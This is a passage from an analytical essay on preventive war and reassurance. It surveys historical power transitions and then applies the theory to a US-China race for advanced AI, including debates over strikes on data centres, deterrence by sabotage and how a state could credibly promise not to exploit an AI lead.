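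Reassurance prevented a war only if the declining state could realistically have fought and its leaders waited because the rising state's conduct had changed what they expected. Comparing cases with and without reassurance may not show whether it works, because rising states do not offer it at random. Fuerst argues that they offer it mainly when the expected power shift is large compared with the costs of fighting, which is when war is most likely. Such a comparison could therefore make reassurance look ineffective even if it reduces the risk of war.

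### Britain and the United States

At the end of the nineteenth century, Britain was declining relative to the United States, which already had a larger economy, was building a modern navy and was pressing its claims. In 1895 President Cleveland told Congress that the United States would resist if Britain took land that an American commission judged to be Venezuela's, and Britain agreed to arbitration. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to stop the United States from controlling a Central American canal alone. Two years later the British member of a tribunal on the Alaskan border voted with the Americans against Canada.

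The American demands were limited to the Western Hemisphere, and the arbitrators in the Venezuelan boundary dispute awarded Britain most of the land. But there is little sign that American restraint persuaded British leaders to accept their decline. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, understood the argument for preventive war but thought the opportunity had passed forty years earlier. He wrote privately in 1902 that Britain could have reduced American power to a manageable level by intervening in the American Civil War, and that a nation does not get two such chances.

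Britain had other reasons to keep the peace with the United States. It could hardly have defended Canada's long land border, the South African War tied down its army from 1899 to 1902, and it needed its best ships in home waters to counter Germany's new fleet. Britain also bought large quantities of American food and cotton. Many British politicians thought of Americans as kin and expected a world under American leadership to be tolerable. This belief about American aims owed more to shared language and political tradition than to anything the United States did to reassure Britain.

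After 1945 the United States did more to help Britain. It lent Britain $3.75 billion in 1946, provided Marshall aid from 1948 and joined the North Atlantic alliance in 1949. But the loan required Britain to let holders of sterling exchange it freely for dollars, which caused a run on the pound in 1947, and Congress ended wartime cooperation on atomic weapons. Shifrinson argues that the United States later became more generous because Britain was useful against the Soviet Union and British forces were growing weaker.

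In the postwar years, British leaders were more afraid that American troops would go home than that the United States would become too strong. They had no motive for preventive war that reassurance could remove, and they could not have fought the United States anyway. The United States also used its superior strength against Britain despite supporting it. In 1956, when Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. The period is therefore good evidence that a rising state may support a useful partner, but it does little to show that such support prevents war.

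### The Soviet Union, 1985–91

Copeland's earlier theory implies that the Soviet Union should have been dangerous in 1985, because it was one of only two great powers, roughly equal to the United States militarily, and falling behind economically. Soviet leaders later suggested that defence had consumed as much as 20% of national income, according to *The rise of China, balance of power theory and US national security*. Yet by the end of 1990 they had given up their hold on Eastern Europe and let a reunited Germany join NATO.

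Copeland attributes this outcome to improved trade expectations. Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted Western technology, credit and markets to revive the economy, and came to expect them if it moderated its foreign policy. Some of the diplomacy fits this account well. At a summit in Malta in December 1989, President Bush offered to work towards lifting restrictions on Soviet trade, and in June 1990 the two leaders signed a trade agreement that Gorbachev had pressed for. The lower American tariffs had not taken effect when the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, so Soviet leaders were acting on hopes of trade.

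The timing of the Soviet concessions fits Copeland's argument less well. Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and announced a cut of 500,000 troops in December 1988, while most American restrictions on trade were still in place. For trade expectations to explain these concessions, Soviet leaders must have become optimistic well before the United States offered formal terms. They may have, but they also could not afford their military spending, which is a simpler reason to cut it.

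In *Deal or No Deal*, Shifrinson (2016) looks at the same years from the American side and finds that the United States preyed on the declining Soviet Union. He reports that in 1990 American officials told Soviet leaders that the new European order would respect Soviet interests and include the Soviet Union, while adopting positions that would leave the United States free to expand its role in Europe after German reunification. His archival evidence shows what American officials wanted, while Copeland's argument depends on what Soviet leaders expected, so both could be right. If so, the Soviet Union declined peacefully partly because its leaders expected better treatment than the United States planned to give them.

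The sharpest dispute is over what the United States promised about NATO. On 9 February 1990, Secretary of State James Baker assured Gorbachev that the alliance would move "not one inch eastward". The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Documents Show U.S. Violated Assurances to Moscow About Limiting NATO* quotes the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, describing his words as part of a "cascade of assurances" by Western leaders. The two sides signed no agreement against expansion, and scholars disagree about what the assurances covered.

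Mark Kramer holds that the negotiators never discussed NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe and that Russian complaints therefore have no basis. Mary Sarotte finds that American, West German and Soviet leaders discussed it briefly in February 1990. The West soon withdrew the idea, but Soviet leaders may have thought they had an understanding. Shifrinson argues that American officials repeated informal assurances through the spring, summer and autumn. He considers such assurances a normal part of diplomacy, even when nobody writes them into a treaty, and concludes that later expansion broke the spirit of the negotiations.

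Richard Maass, one of Copeland's reviewers, begins an exchange with Shifrinson by acknowledging substantial evidence of an American offer (Maass and Shifrinson 2017, *Correspondence*). Trachtenberg (2021), in *The United States and the NATO Non-extension Assurances of 1990*, also concludes that American leaders were generally explicit that NATO would not take in former members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, but he does not think they meant to mislead.

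The disagreement between Shifrinson and Trachtenberg corresponds to the two kinds of uncertainty that Copeland distinguished. The United States hid its aims in 1990 if Shifrinson is right, or meant what it said and later changed its mind if Trachtenberg is. The result for Russia was much the same either way, because NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. By contrast, the written limits that the Soviet Union obtained on foreign troops and nuclear weapons in the former East Germany outlasted the Soviet state.

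Even if the assurances did cover Eastern Europe, Soviet leaders may not have believed them. Shifrinson himself says it remains unclear whether and why they did. West Germany also paid billions of marks towards withdrawing and rehousing Soviet troops, and this benefit, unlike the assurances, did not depend on trust. Above all, a preventive war would have risked nuclear destruction without ending the stagnation that was causing Soviet decline. Reassurance probably better explains why the Soviet Union gave up so much so quickly than why it did not attack.

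### France and Germany

France feared a rising Germany both before and after the Second World War. In the 1930s Hitler offered some signs of moderate aims. According to Fuerst, Hitler joined arms talks at Geneva because he did not want to provoke the other powers too soon, although he never intended to accept any limits. In January 1934 he signed a non-aggression pact with Poland. In March 1936 he sent about 22,000 soldiers into the Rhineland, the German border region that treaties required to stay demilitarised, and kept the force small to avoid appearing to prepare for an attack on France. Signalling models predict this kind of behaviour from a hostile state that needs time to grow.

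French leaders were hopeful only briefly. In February 1933, Prime Minister Édouard Daladier told the Senate that he saw no difference between Hitler's foreign policy and that of his predecessors. By April, French intelligence was warning that Germany was preparing for military aggression, and in May Daladier estimated that Germany would need five or six years to be ready for an effort like that of 1914.

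France stood aside mainly because its leaders thought a war would be too damaging. They had built their army for defence, and General Maurice Gamelin said it could not attack until the twelfth day of mobilisation. He predicted a war of attrition against 120 German divisions. French commanders overstated German strength, partly to obtain more money, but the estimates still discouraged action. France would not act without Britain, which would not help drive the Germans out of the Rhineland. The Depression and the public's memory of the last war made ministers still more reluctant.

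Hitler told his commanders in February 1933 that rearmament would be Germany's most dangerous period, because France would attack if it had real statesmen. By 1935 he had concluded that France had missed its chance. He had planned to destroy Czechoslovakia by force, but in September 1938, after Britain mobilised its fleet and France called up several hundred thousand men, he settled for the Sudetenland, the country's largely German-speaking border region. France had let Germany grow stronger for five years despite believing it was hostile, so a declining state's failure to attack is weak evidence that it trusts its rival.

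Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. On this account, the leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour by the Rhineland crisis, but that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. Appeasement therefore followed the logic of preventive war in reverse, since a state that expects to become relatively stronger should postpone a war. This interpretation fits poorly with Powell's, in which British leaders kept conceding because they were unsure how far Hitler would go.

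Hitler, by contrast, told senior military and political leaders in November 1937 that Germany had to fight by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries' rearmament would by then be eroding its lead. Germany was still gaining on France, but Hitler already expected it to decline relative to its opponents as a whole. Because they had waited to rearm, he too had a motive for preventive war.

After the war, West Germany's economy recovered quickly, and its steel output passed France's in June 1949. Fuerst acknowledges that France never seriously considered using force, since Germany was defeated and occupied. But France could obstruct West Germany's recovery by demanding international control of the coal and steel of the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and by vetoing West German membership of NATO. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer took French fears seriously. In a newspaper interview in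 November 1949, he said that what mattered was whether France considered Germany harmless, regardless of whether it was actually dangerous.

West Germany accepted limits under three agreements:

| Agreement | What West Germany accepted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| European Coal and Steel Community (1951) | A common authority over the materials it would need to rearm | Took effect in July 1952 |
| European Defence Community (1952) | Troops only within a European army, limits on arms production and no direct membership of NATO | Failed in the French parliament in 1954 |
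| London and Paris agreements (1954) | No production of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, guided missiles, strategic bombers or heavy warships; at most 12 divisions; arms inspections | West Germany rearmed within NATO from 1955 |

French leaders said these limits mattered to them. Robert Schuman, the foreign minister, wrote to Adenauer in 1952 that the coal and steel agreement had created new trust. At the London conference in 1954, Adenauer's offer to give up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons broke a deadlock over how to control German arms production. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France then told French embassies that the new inspection body, a British guarantee and Germany's self-restraint were effective safeguards.

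Fuerst's model predicted that a rising state would rely on political promises and limit its own power only if those promises were too burdensome or unreliable. West Germany did promise never to use force to reunite the country or change its borders, but he finds that this played at best a secondary role. He argues that France had little faith in promises from a state with Germany's recent history and very new democratic institutions. The limits on weapons and industry helped even though France did not fully trust West Germany, because they reduced what a future German government could do.

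France had other reasons to accept German rearmament, however. The United States threatened to reconsider its commitment to defend Europe if France blocked rearmament, and France needed American aid. Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent. France also increasingly feared the Soviet Union, and German troops would be useful against it. France itself had proposed the coal and steel community and the European army. Fuerst replies that in 1954 France was still threatening to veto German membership of NATO unless it got limits on German rearmament. He admits that nobody can say how long France could have resisted American pressure.

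He also tries to explain why France rejected the European army but accepted similar limits on Germany a few months later. He argues that Western rearmament had made France feel safer by 1954, so it needed less reassurance. But the European army would also have absorbed much of France's own army, which the later agreement left under French control. That difference and the British divisions explain the change at least as well.

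Of the four cases, the postwar one offers the clearest evidence that reassurance changed a declining state's policy. It made France more willing to accept German rearmament, but no war was in prospect at the time.

### China's peaceful rise

The United States has been declining relative to China for several decades, although it is still ahead by many measures. From the late 1990s, Chinese leaders tried to convince other countries that they had nothing to fear from China's growth. Zheng Bijian, an influential Communist Party thinker, popularised the phrase "peaceful rise" in 2003. Officials soon preferred "peaceful development", partly because "rise" sounded threatening. President Xi Jinping was still using similar language in 2014, when he said the world was big enough for two great nations.

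China's conduct partly supported this message. It joined the World Trade Organization, settled most of its land borders, signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea with its South-East Asian neighbours, and hosted talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. American governments were hopeful enough to encourage trade, but they kept their alliances and forces in Asia. By 2017 official American strategy described China as a power that wanted to overturn the existing order.

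These acts differ in how much they reveal about China's aims. Joining the World Trade Organization revealed little, because it also helped China grow. Border settlements are better evidence, because they required China to give up some of its claims, often in favour of much weaker neighbours. But secure land borders also let a state concentrate its forces at sea, which a hostile China would have wanted.

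China's small nuclear arsenal was perhaps the most informative sign of its intentions. In 2018 *The rise of China, balance of power theory and US national security* called China's nuclear restraint "particularly interesting" because it could have built a much larger force. A state planning to confront the United States would have had good reason to build one. But the restraint did not last. American defence officials put the stockpile at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. This kind of restraint is good evidence of a state's current aims, but it guarantees little about the future because the state can usually build the weapons later.

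China's warhead build-up does not prove that its earlier restraint was a pretence. China may have hidden hostile aims until it was strong enough to pursue them, but its aims may also have changed under new leaders. Or it may have wanted security throughout and concluded that American missile defences and growing hostility made a small arsenal unsafe.

Observers have disagreed in the same way about China's conduct in Asia. Alastair Iain Johnston, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy, argued in 2013 that American commentators had exaggerated how far Chinese diplomacy hardened around 2010, except in the South China Sea. China then declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea and built military bases on artificial islands, which made the more suspicious reading easier to defend. The 2018 article quotes Ely Ratner, an American strategist, who thought China wanted the United States to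 have weaker alliances, fewer partners and less access to markets. It also cites Adam Liff's observation that China feared containment by American alliances but had not proposed "concrete, viable alternatives" for keeping the region secure. Chinese leaders were asking others to trust their intentions while offering few limits on China's future choices.

The absence of war is weak evidence about whether China's reassurance campaign worked. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, an ocean separates it from the United States, and a war would have wrecked trade that both countries valued. The campaign may have delayed American efforts to contain China, and a hostile China would have gained from that delay as much as a benign one.

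### Counting declines and wars

Larger samples can show whether these four cases are typical. MacDonald and Parent (2011), in *Graceful Decline*, examined eighteen cases since 1870 of what they call acute relative decline, in which a great power fell in the ranking by share of world GDP. They found that the declining states frequently retrenched, often successfully, and that the rate of decline could explain how far they retrenched and in what form. Democratic politics, bureaucracies and interest groups hindered retrenchment less than earlier explanations had supposed.

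This is strong evidence against the idea that decline usually leads to preventive war, but weaker evidence about how states respond when they expect to decline, because the sample contains only states that had already fallen in rank. A state that fought early and kept its rank would not appear in it. Economic output is also an imperfect measure of the decline that worries leaders. A country can fall behind economically without expecting its rival to threaten it, or keep its economic rank while a railway or a new weapon changes the military balance.

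A state may cut its commitments without being reassured, because it cannot afford them, but rising states may make retrenchment easier. In *Twilight of the Titans*, MacDonald and Parent examine great-power transitions since 1870 and find that both rising and declining powers have strong incentives to moderate their behaviour during them. If so, some apparent successes of reassurance may be cases where two states separately decided that confrontation was unwise.

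The political scientist Graham Allison's count is much more alarming. In 12 of the 16 cases he lists from the past five hundred years, a rising power's challenge to a ruling one ended in war. The 2018 article on China questions whether this overturns other research, because Allison chose his cases ad hoc. His total also does not separate preventive wars from others, since a war during a power shift may begin for other reasons, or the rising state may start it.

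Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tested the preventive argument more directly. Earlier statistical work had trouble doing so because data on past power do not show what leaders expected. Bell and Johnson used a statistical model to forecast states' future power and estimate each state's future chance of winning a war against another. As the commitment problem predicts, when one state's expected chance of winning rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

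Their result is compatible with the evidence that decline usually passes peacefully. If, hypothetically, an expected power shift doubled the yearly risk of war between two states from one in a thousand to two, it would be an important cause of war, but 998 of every thousand such years would still be peaceful. The forecasts are the researchers' own estimates, and leaders in 1936 or 1985 may have expected something quite different, as Gamelin's 120 divisions suggest. Testing whether power shifts raise the risk of war also does not show whether reassurance lowers it. Showing that would require a record of what each rising state offered and what its rival believed.

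Fuerst's third case comes closer to the missing comparison because it combines an expected power shift with no reassurance. Between 1952 and 1956 Egypt was gaining on Israel, and the Egyptian government was unwilling to reassure Israel for domestic reasons. Fuerst largely attributes Israel's 1956 attack in the Sinai to this. His theory predicts this outcome, but Israel also had the advantage that Britain and France were ready to fight Egypt at the same time. France had no such advantage in the Rhineland crisis.

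## Could gains in AI capability give a state reason to strike first?

The United States may be the rising state in artificial intelligence, although most discussions of its rivalry with China treat China as the rising state. American companies build most of the leading AI systems. If AI becomes a major source of power, the United States, already the stronger of the two, could gain the most from it at first, and China would have reason to fear decline.

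Anthropic, an American AI company, argues that Chinese developers have world-class talent but too little computing power to keep up with American developers. It says they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and by training their models to mimic American ones. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has an interest in making this argument. If the argument is right, Chinese leaders could fear for both their country's future strength and its access to advanced chips.

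Chinese leaders may not expect such a decline, however. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, finds that the Chinese government is giving higher priority to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. It also finds that AGI is not the guiding goal for China's AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, or AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

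But IAPS expects Chinese intelligence to follow American projects closely, so a breakthrough could change Chinese expectations quickly and leave the United States little time to reassure China.

The United States would become the declining state if China built AGI first. It might also see itself as declining if it built AGI first, because it would then be at the height of its power and could expect China to catch up.

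### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AI could eventually let the leading actor maintain and consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure, but the rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also be safe from nuclear retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy.

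Early war becomes much more attractive if the rival's advantage is likely to be permanent. In the earlier two-period example, suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to zero. Waiting is then worth at most 1.1, so war now is better only if the state's present chance of winning is above 60%. If the rival's advantage would last for nine later periods instead of one, any chance above 12% is enough. The damage from nuclear war makes early war less attractive. If war now would do the declining state damage worth 5, half the total at stake over the ten periods, the threshold rises to 61%. If the damage would exceed 8.9, even certain victory would not justify war.

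Arguments that AI could provide such an advantage usually start with AI systems that do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system working at once, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A six-month lead would then be worth five years of progress at the old rate, unless the follower had sped up too. The leader might use its AI to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that stopped any retaliation.

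James Fearon, whose bargaining model treats preventive war as a commitment problem, doubts that AGI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025) that a disarming strike would be extremely complex and impossible to test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and add other means of delivery. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

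In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay in a personal newsletter, Pimpale replies that a state with better AI could overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender could devise new ones. He estimates that a state could break out of mutual deterrence two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. This is one writer's estimate, and if it is right, the defender would still have years to enlarge its arsenal or attack.

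CNAS questions an earlier step in the argument, because a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power. That requires systems that can do specific, valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report two further doubts. New ideas have to go through procurement and production, and espionage might make any lead short-lived. But they also warn against confidence in either direction, suggesting that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

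Fearon's argument is persuasive for AI that falls well short of superintelligence, because an attacker that missed even a few warheads could lose its own cities. But nuclear weapons did not preserve Soviet influence in Central Europe in 1990, and a rival that was dominant below the nuclear level could likewise impose bad terms on a nuclear state without first destroying its weapons.

Forecasts of the speed of the shift vary widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that estimated a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and say that many now expect AGI within a decade. More than half of the respondents also saw at least an even chance that technological progress would be more than ten times faster within five years of that point. A shift that fast would leave little time for the gradual adjustments that, in Powell's model, keep a large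 loss of power peaceful.

These forecasts give little information about military power. Rendall and colleagues point out that analysts cannot count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same system and disagree about which of them it favoured.

### When would leaders choose to attack?

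In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask how it would affect peace. A later version of the paper uses four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*. The table shows how each variable affects the pressure to attack.

| Variable | Pressure is higher if leaders expect | Pressure is lower if leaders expect |
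|---|---|---|
| The shift in the balance of power | A large, rapid and lasting shift | A gradual shift, with time to catch up |
| The effectiveness of preventive strategies | That force can stop the rival's programme | That the programme would survive or soon recover |
| The costs of preventive strategies | That the fighting will stay limited | Escalation to a general war |
| The inevitability of conflict | That the rival will attack or make excessive demands once it is stronger | Demands they can live with |

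Burdette and Demelash find that the pressure to strike first is highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect that whichever state develops and adopts it first will keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the state that is behind has less reason to fear that it will never catch up.

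How well an attack would work depends on how developers build AGI. If they need a few enormous data centres, an attacker has obvious targets. If they can use many smaller sites, or if better software reduces the computing power they need, an attacker might not find or destroy enough of them. A strike would also leave much of the rival's knowledge intact, so it might only delay the programme. Rendall and colleagues note that it is also unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

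The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would probably suffer very heavy losses if it attacked the other. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They add that a state might still take the risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. It would be more likely to do so if it could see that the rival's AI was already improving itself rapidly.

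Reassurance can help most with the fourth variable. A promise not to attack would again not be enough, though, because Burdette and Demelash also count excessive coercive demands as a form of conflict.

They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. For an attack to make sense, leaders would have to believe that AGI was about to shift power permanently, that the shift would leave them vulnerable to enemies intent on destroying them, and that they could stop it by force without starting a general war that might destroy them. The last belief is especially hard to hold, because an attack big enough to cripple a superpower's AI programme could easily look like the start of a general war.

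The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Both versions also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

Copeland's theory suggests that a state with a monopoly on AGI would have more reason to strike first than a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. The state with the monopoly is a dominant power that expects to decline. It knows from experience what AGI can do, and it may have new weapons to attack with. The other state has to act on a forecast and may already be weaker. If the United States built AGI first, China might therefore have to reassure it about Chinese efforts to catch up, while also seeking reassurance about how the United States would use its lead.

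These conclusions are judgements about three scenarios, since no state has yet faced the choice. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* draws on earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons. It concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make preventive action seem more urgent, or could discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

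The nuclear precedent suggests that the chance of a preventive strike is low. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. But leaders might fear that a rival's AI would make their own nuclear weapons useless, a threat that a Chinese bomb did not pose to the United States.

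AI could also contribute to a war even if no one attacks an AI programme. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states are much more likely to act against a rival's AI programme. They argue that a superpower would see a rival's vastly more powerful AI as a threat to its survival and would disable the project instead of waiting. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. If each side knows that the other can sabotage its attempt to gain dominance, neither should try.

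They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

- Espionage against AI developers and their facilities.
- Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or quietly degrading a system while it is being trained.
- Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- Physical attacks on the same targets.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

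Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because less escalatory measures should be enough. They also think a state could not easily protect its project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still compromise it.

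To keep the standoff stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states make clear what would provoke each kind of response, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify those centres. It also recommends that states allow inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

Under MAIM, a declining state doesn't have to trust its rival's intentions, because it can stop the rival from gaining a decisive lead. This resembles the remedy of slower growth in the two-period model, except that the declining state imposes the limit. If the threat doesn't deter the rival, carrying it out means attacking preventively. Peace then depends on the rival accepting the damage without escalating.

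Secrecy is also a problem for deterrence through sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think it helps that training runs are unpredictable, because this provides cover for sabotage. Yet they also say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. A government that can't tell an attack from a software fault will not be deterred by the attack, and may blame its rival for failures the rival did not cause. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that covert attacks also weaken threats to retaliate, because it is hard to identify who carried them out.

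RAND researchers first responded in the month the proposal appeared, in a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr credits MAIM with starting a necessary debate but objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. He would rely instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

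*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) partly supports the proposal. In its game-theory models of the United States and China, mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, but the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Hendrycks and colleagues may therefore be right that states would sabotage each other, but too optimistic about whether this would keep the peace.

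*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare for AGI however it develops. It recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win or slow the race.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether data centres should be vulnerable. If AGI depends on very large computing facilities, Burdette and Demelash want states to disperse them, harden them and build spares so that an attack would achieve little, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them exposed so that no one can safely bid for dominance. Hardened facilities are less tempting to attack, but a rival that sees construction begin may strike before the work is finished.

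A state could avoid some of this danger by concentrating on defences that reduce what a rival could do with an AI lead, such as more secure nuclear forces and better protection for power grids. These defences do not shield the state's own bid for dominance. If China were confident in its own defences of this kind, it would have less reason to attack American data centres, however well the United States protected them. The same would be true of the United States if China pulled ahead.

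### Proposals to strike Chinese data centres

In August 2026, CNAS recommended that the American government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, discusses diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. He wants officials to weigh the risk that strikes would lead to a general war.

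OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, presents the CNAS report as a proposal for strikes and says critics widely consider it reckless. The entry's AI-generated summary omits that the report formally recommends an exercise rather than strikes. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI. Still, Stokes asks the government to consider attacking a nuclear-armed state to stop it from acquiring a technology.

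The report's own analysis weakens the case for striking first. If AGI does not automatically bring dominance, the United States would probably have time to respond after China built it. CNAS recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology in that event, which would be far less dangerous than a strike. An attack would make sense only if China's lead were likely to be both sudden and lasting.

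Chinese leaders who read such proposals may conclude that the United States would use force to keep its lead, even though governments plan for many wars they do not intend to fight and a think tank does not speak for the government. They would then see conflict as more likely and find American assurances harder to believe.

### The risk of warning leaders

Whether leaders attack depends on what they believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. Mueller argues that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could lead to preventive action even if no such strike were technically possible. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. They need leaders to understand how powerful AI may become, but the leaders who understand this are the most likely to consider attacking a rival that is close to building such AI.

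In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that AGI might produce "a decisive wonder weapon" and a significant advantage for the first state to have it (The Washington Times, 2025). RAND wanted lawmakers to prepare for this possibility. But the warning would also give a senator who believed it more reason to support stopping China by force, and a Chinese official who read it more reason to fear American AI.

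Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes preventive war less likely but also leads policymakers to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer because it would give states a shared understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage replies that speed encourages developers to cut corners on safety, and that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

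Advisers could make their warnings about a rival's AI less dangerous by including the reasons to doubt that it would give a decisive advantage. A leader who has heard Fearon's argument has less reason to panic over a rival's breakthrough than one who has heard only that AI could produce decisive weapons. This would help only if Fearon's argument continues to look sound as AI improves.

They could also stress the risks of AI to the state that builds it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to managing risk. If both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks of haste, both are likely to accelerate. If they think the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

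The model leaves out the option of attacking the other country. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state loses control of its AI, every other state is in danger too. Leaders who accept this have a reason to stop a rival's project even if they are sure the rival means them no harm, so reassurance about its intentions would not be enough.

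## What could make a promise not to exploit an AI lead believable?

A promise might ease the fear that a state will deliberately use AI against others, but it cannot remove the danger that the state will lose control of its AI. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of rival states, even if AI systems would make it easy. The United States could keep building powerful AI and would give up only this use of it.

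The state with the AI lead would restrain itself out of self-interest, since a war with a nuclear-armed rival would do it enormous harm even if it won. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War, when it at times designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. Patell and Guest argue only that restraint deserves comparison with other ways to avoid war, not that it is the best one.

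The government would have to make the promise, although private companies build the leading systems. In 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, so it can already buy what they develop. Rivals may also think the companies are closer to the state than they are. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, as a sign of American state power.

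### Why a hostile state would pay to look benign

AI worsens two familiar obstacles to reassurance. First, a future gain in power may be so large that it outweighs any sacrifice the United States makes now, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need the allies and trading partners who could punish it. Second, the state's aims may change. No official has ever held that much power, so a rival cannot learn much from how officials behaved without it, and may expect the prospect of dominance to make them more aggressive.

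Patell and Guest adapt a standard signalling model to this situation. A rising state of unknown type chooses a costly signal, and its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival waits, the rising state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and a hostile state would gain 30 by exploiting its advantage, while a benign state would gain nothing. Suppose also that the state signals with a sunk cost, a loss it takes now whatever it does later. A benign state will accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid the war. A hostile state will accept up to 40, because peace saves it the 10 and lets it take the 30. It will therefore copy any signal a benign state would send, and the rival learns nothing. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because they come later but are the same whether or not the state exploits its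 lead. This result assumes that the signal is equally costly for both types, so scrapping weapons that only a conqueror would need can still reveal something.

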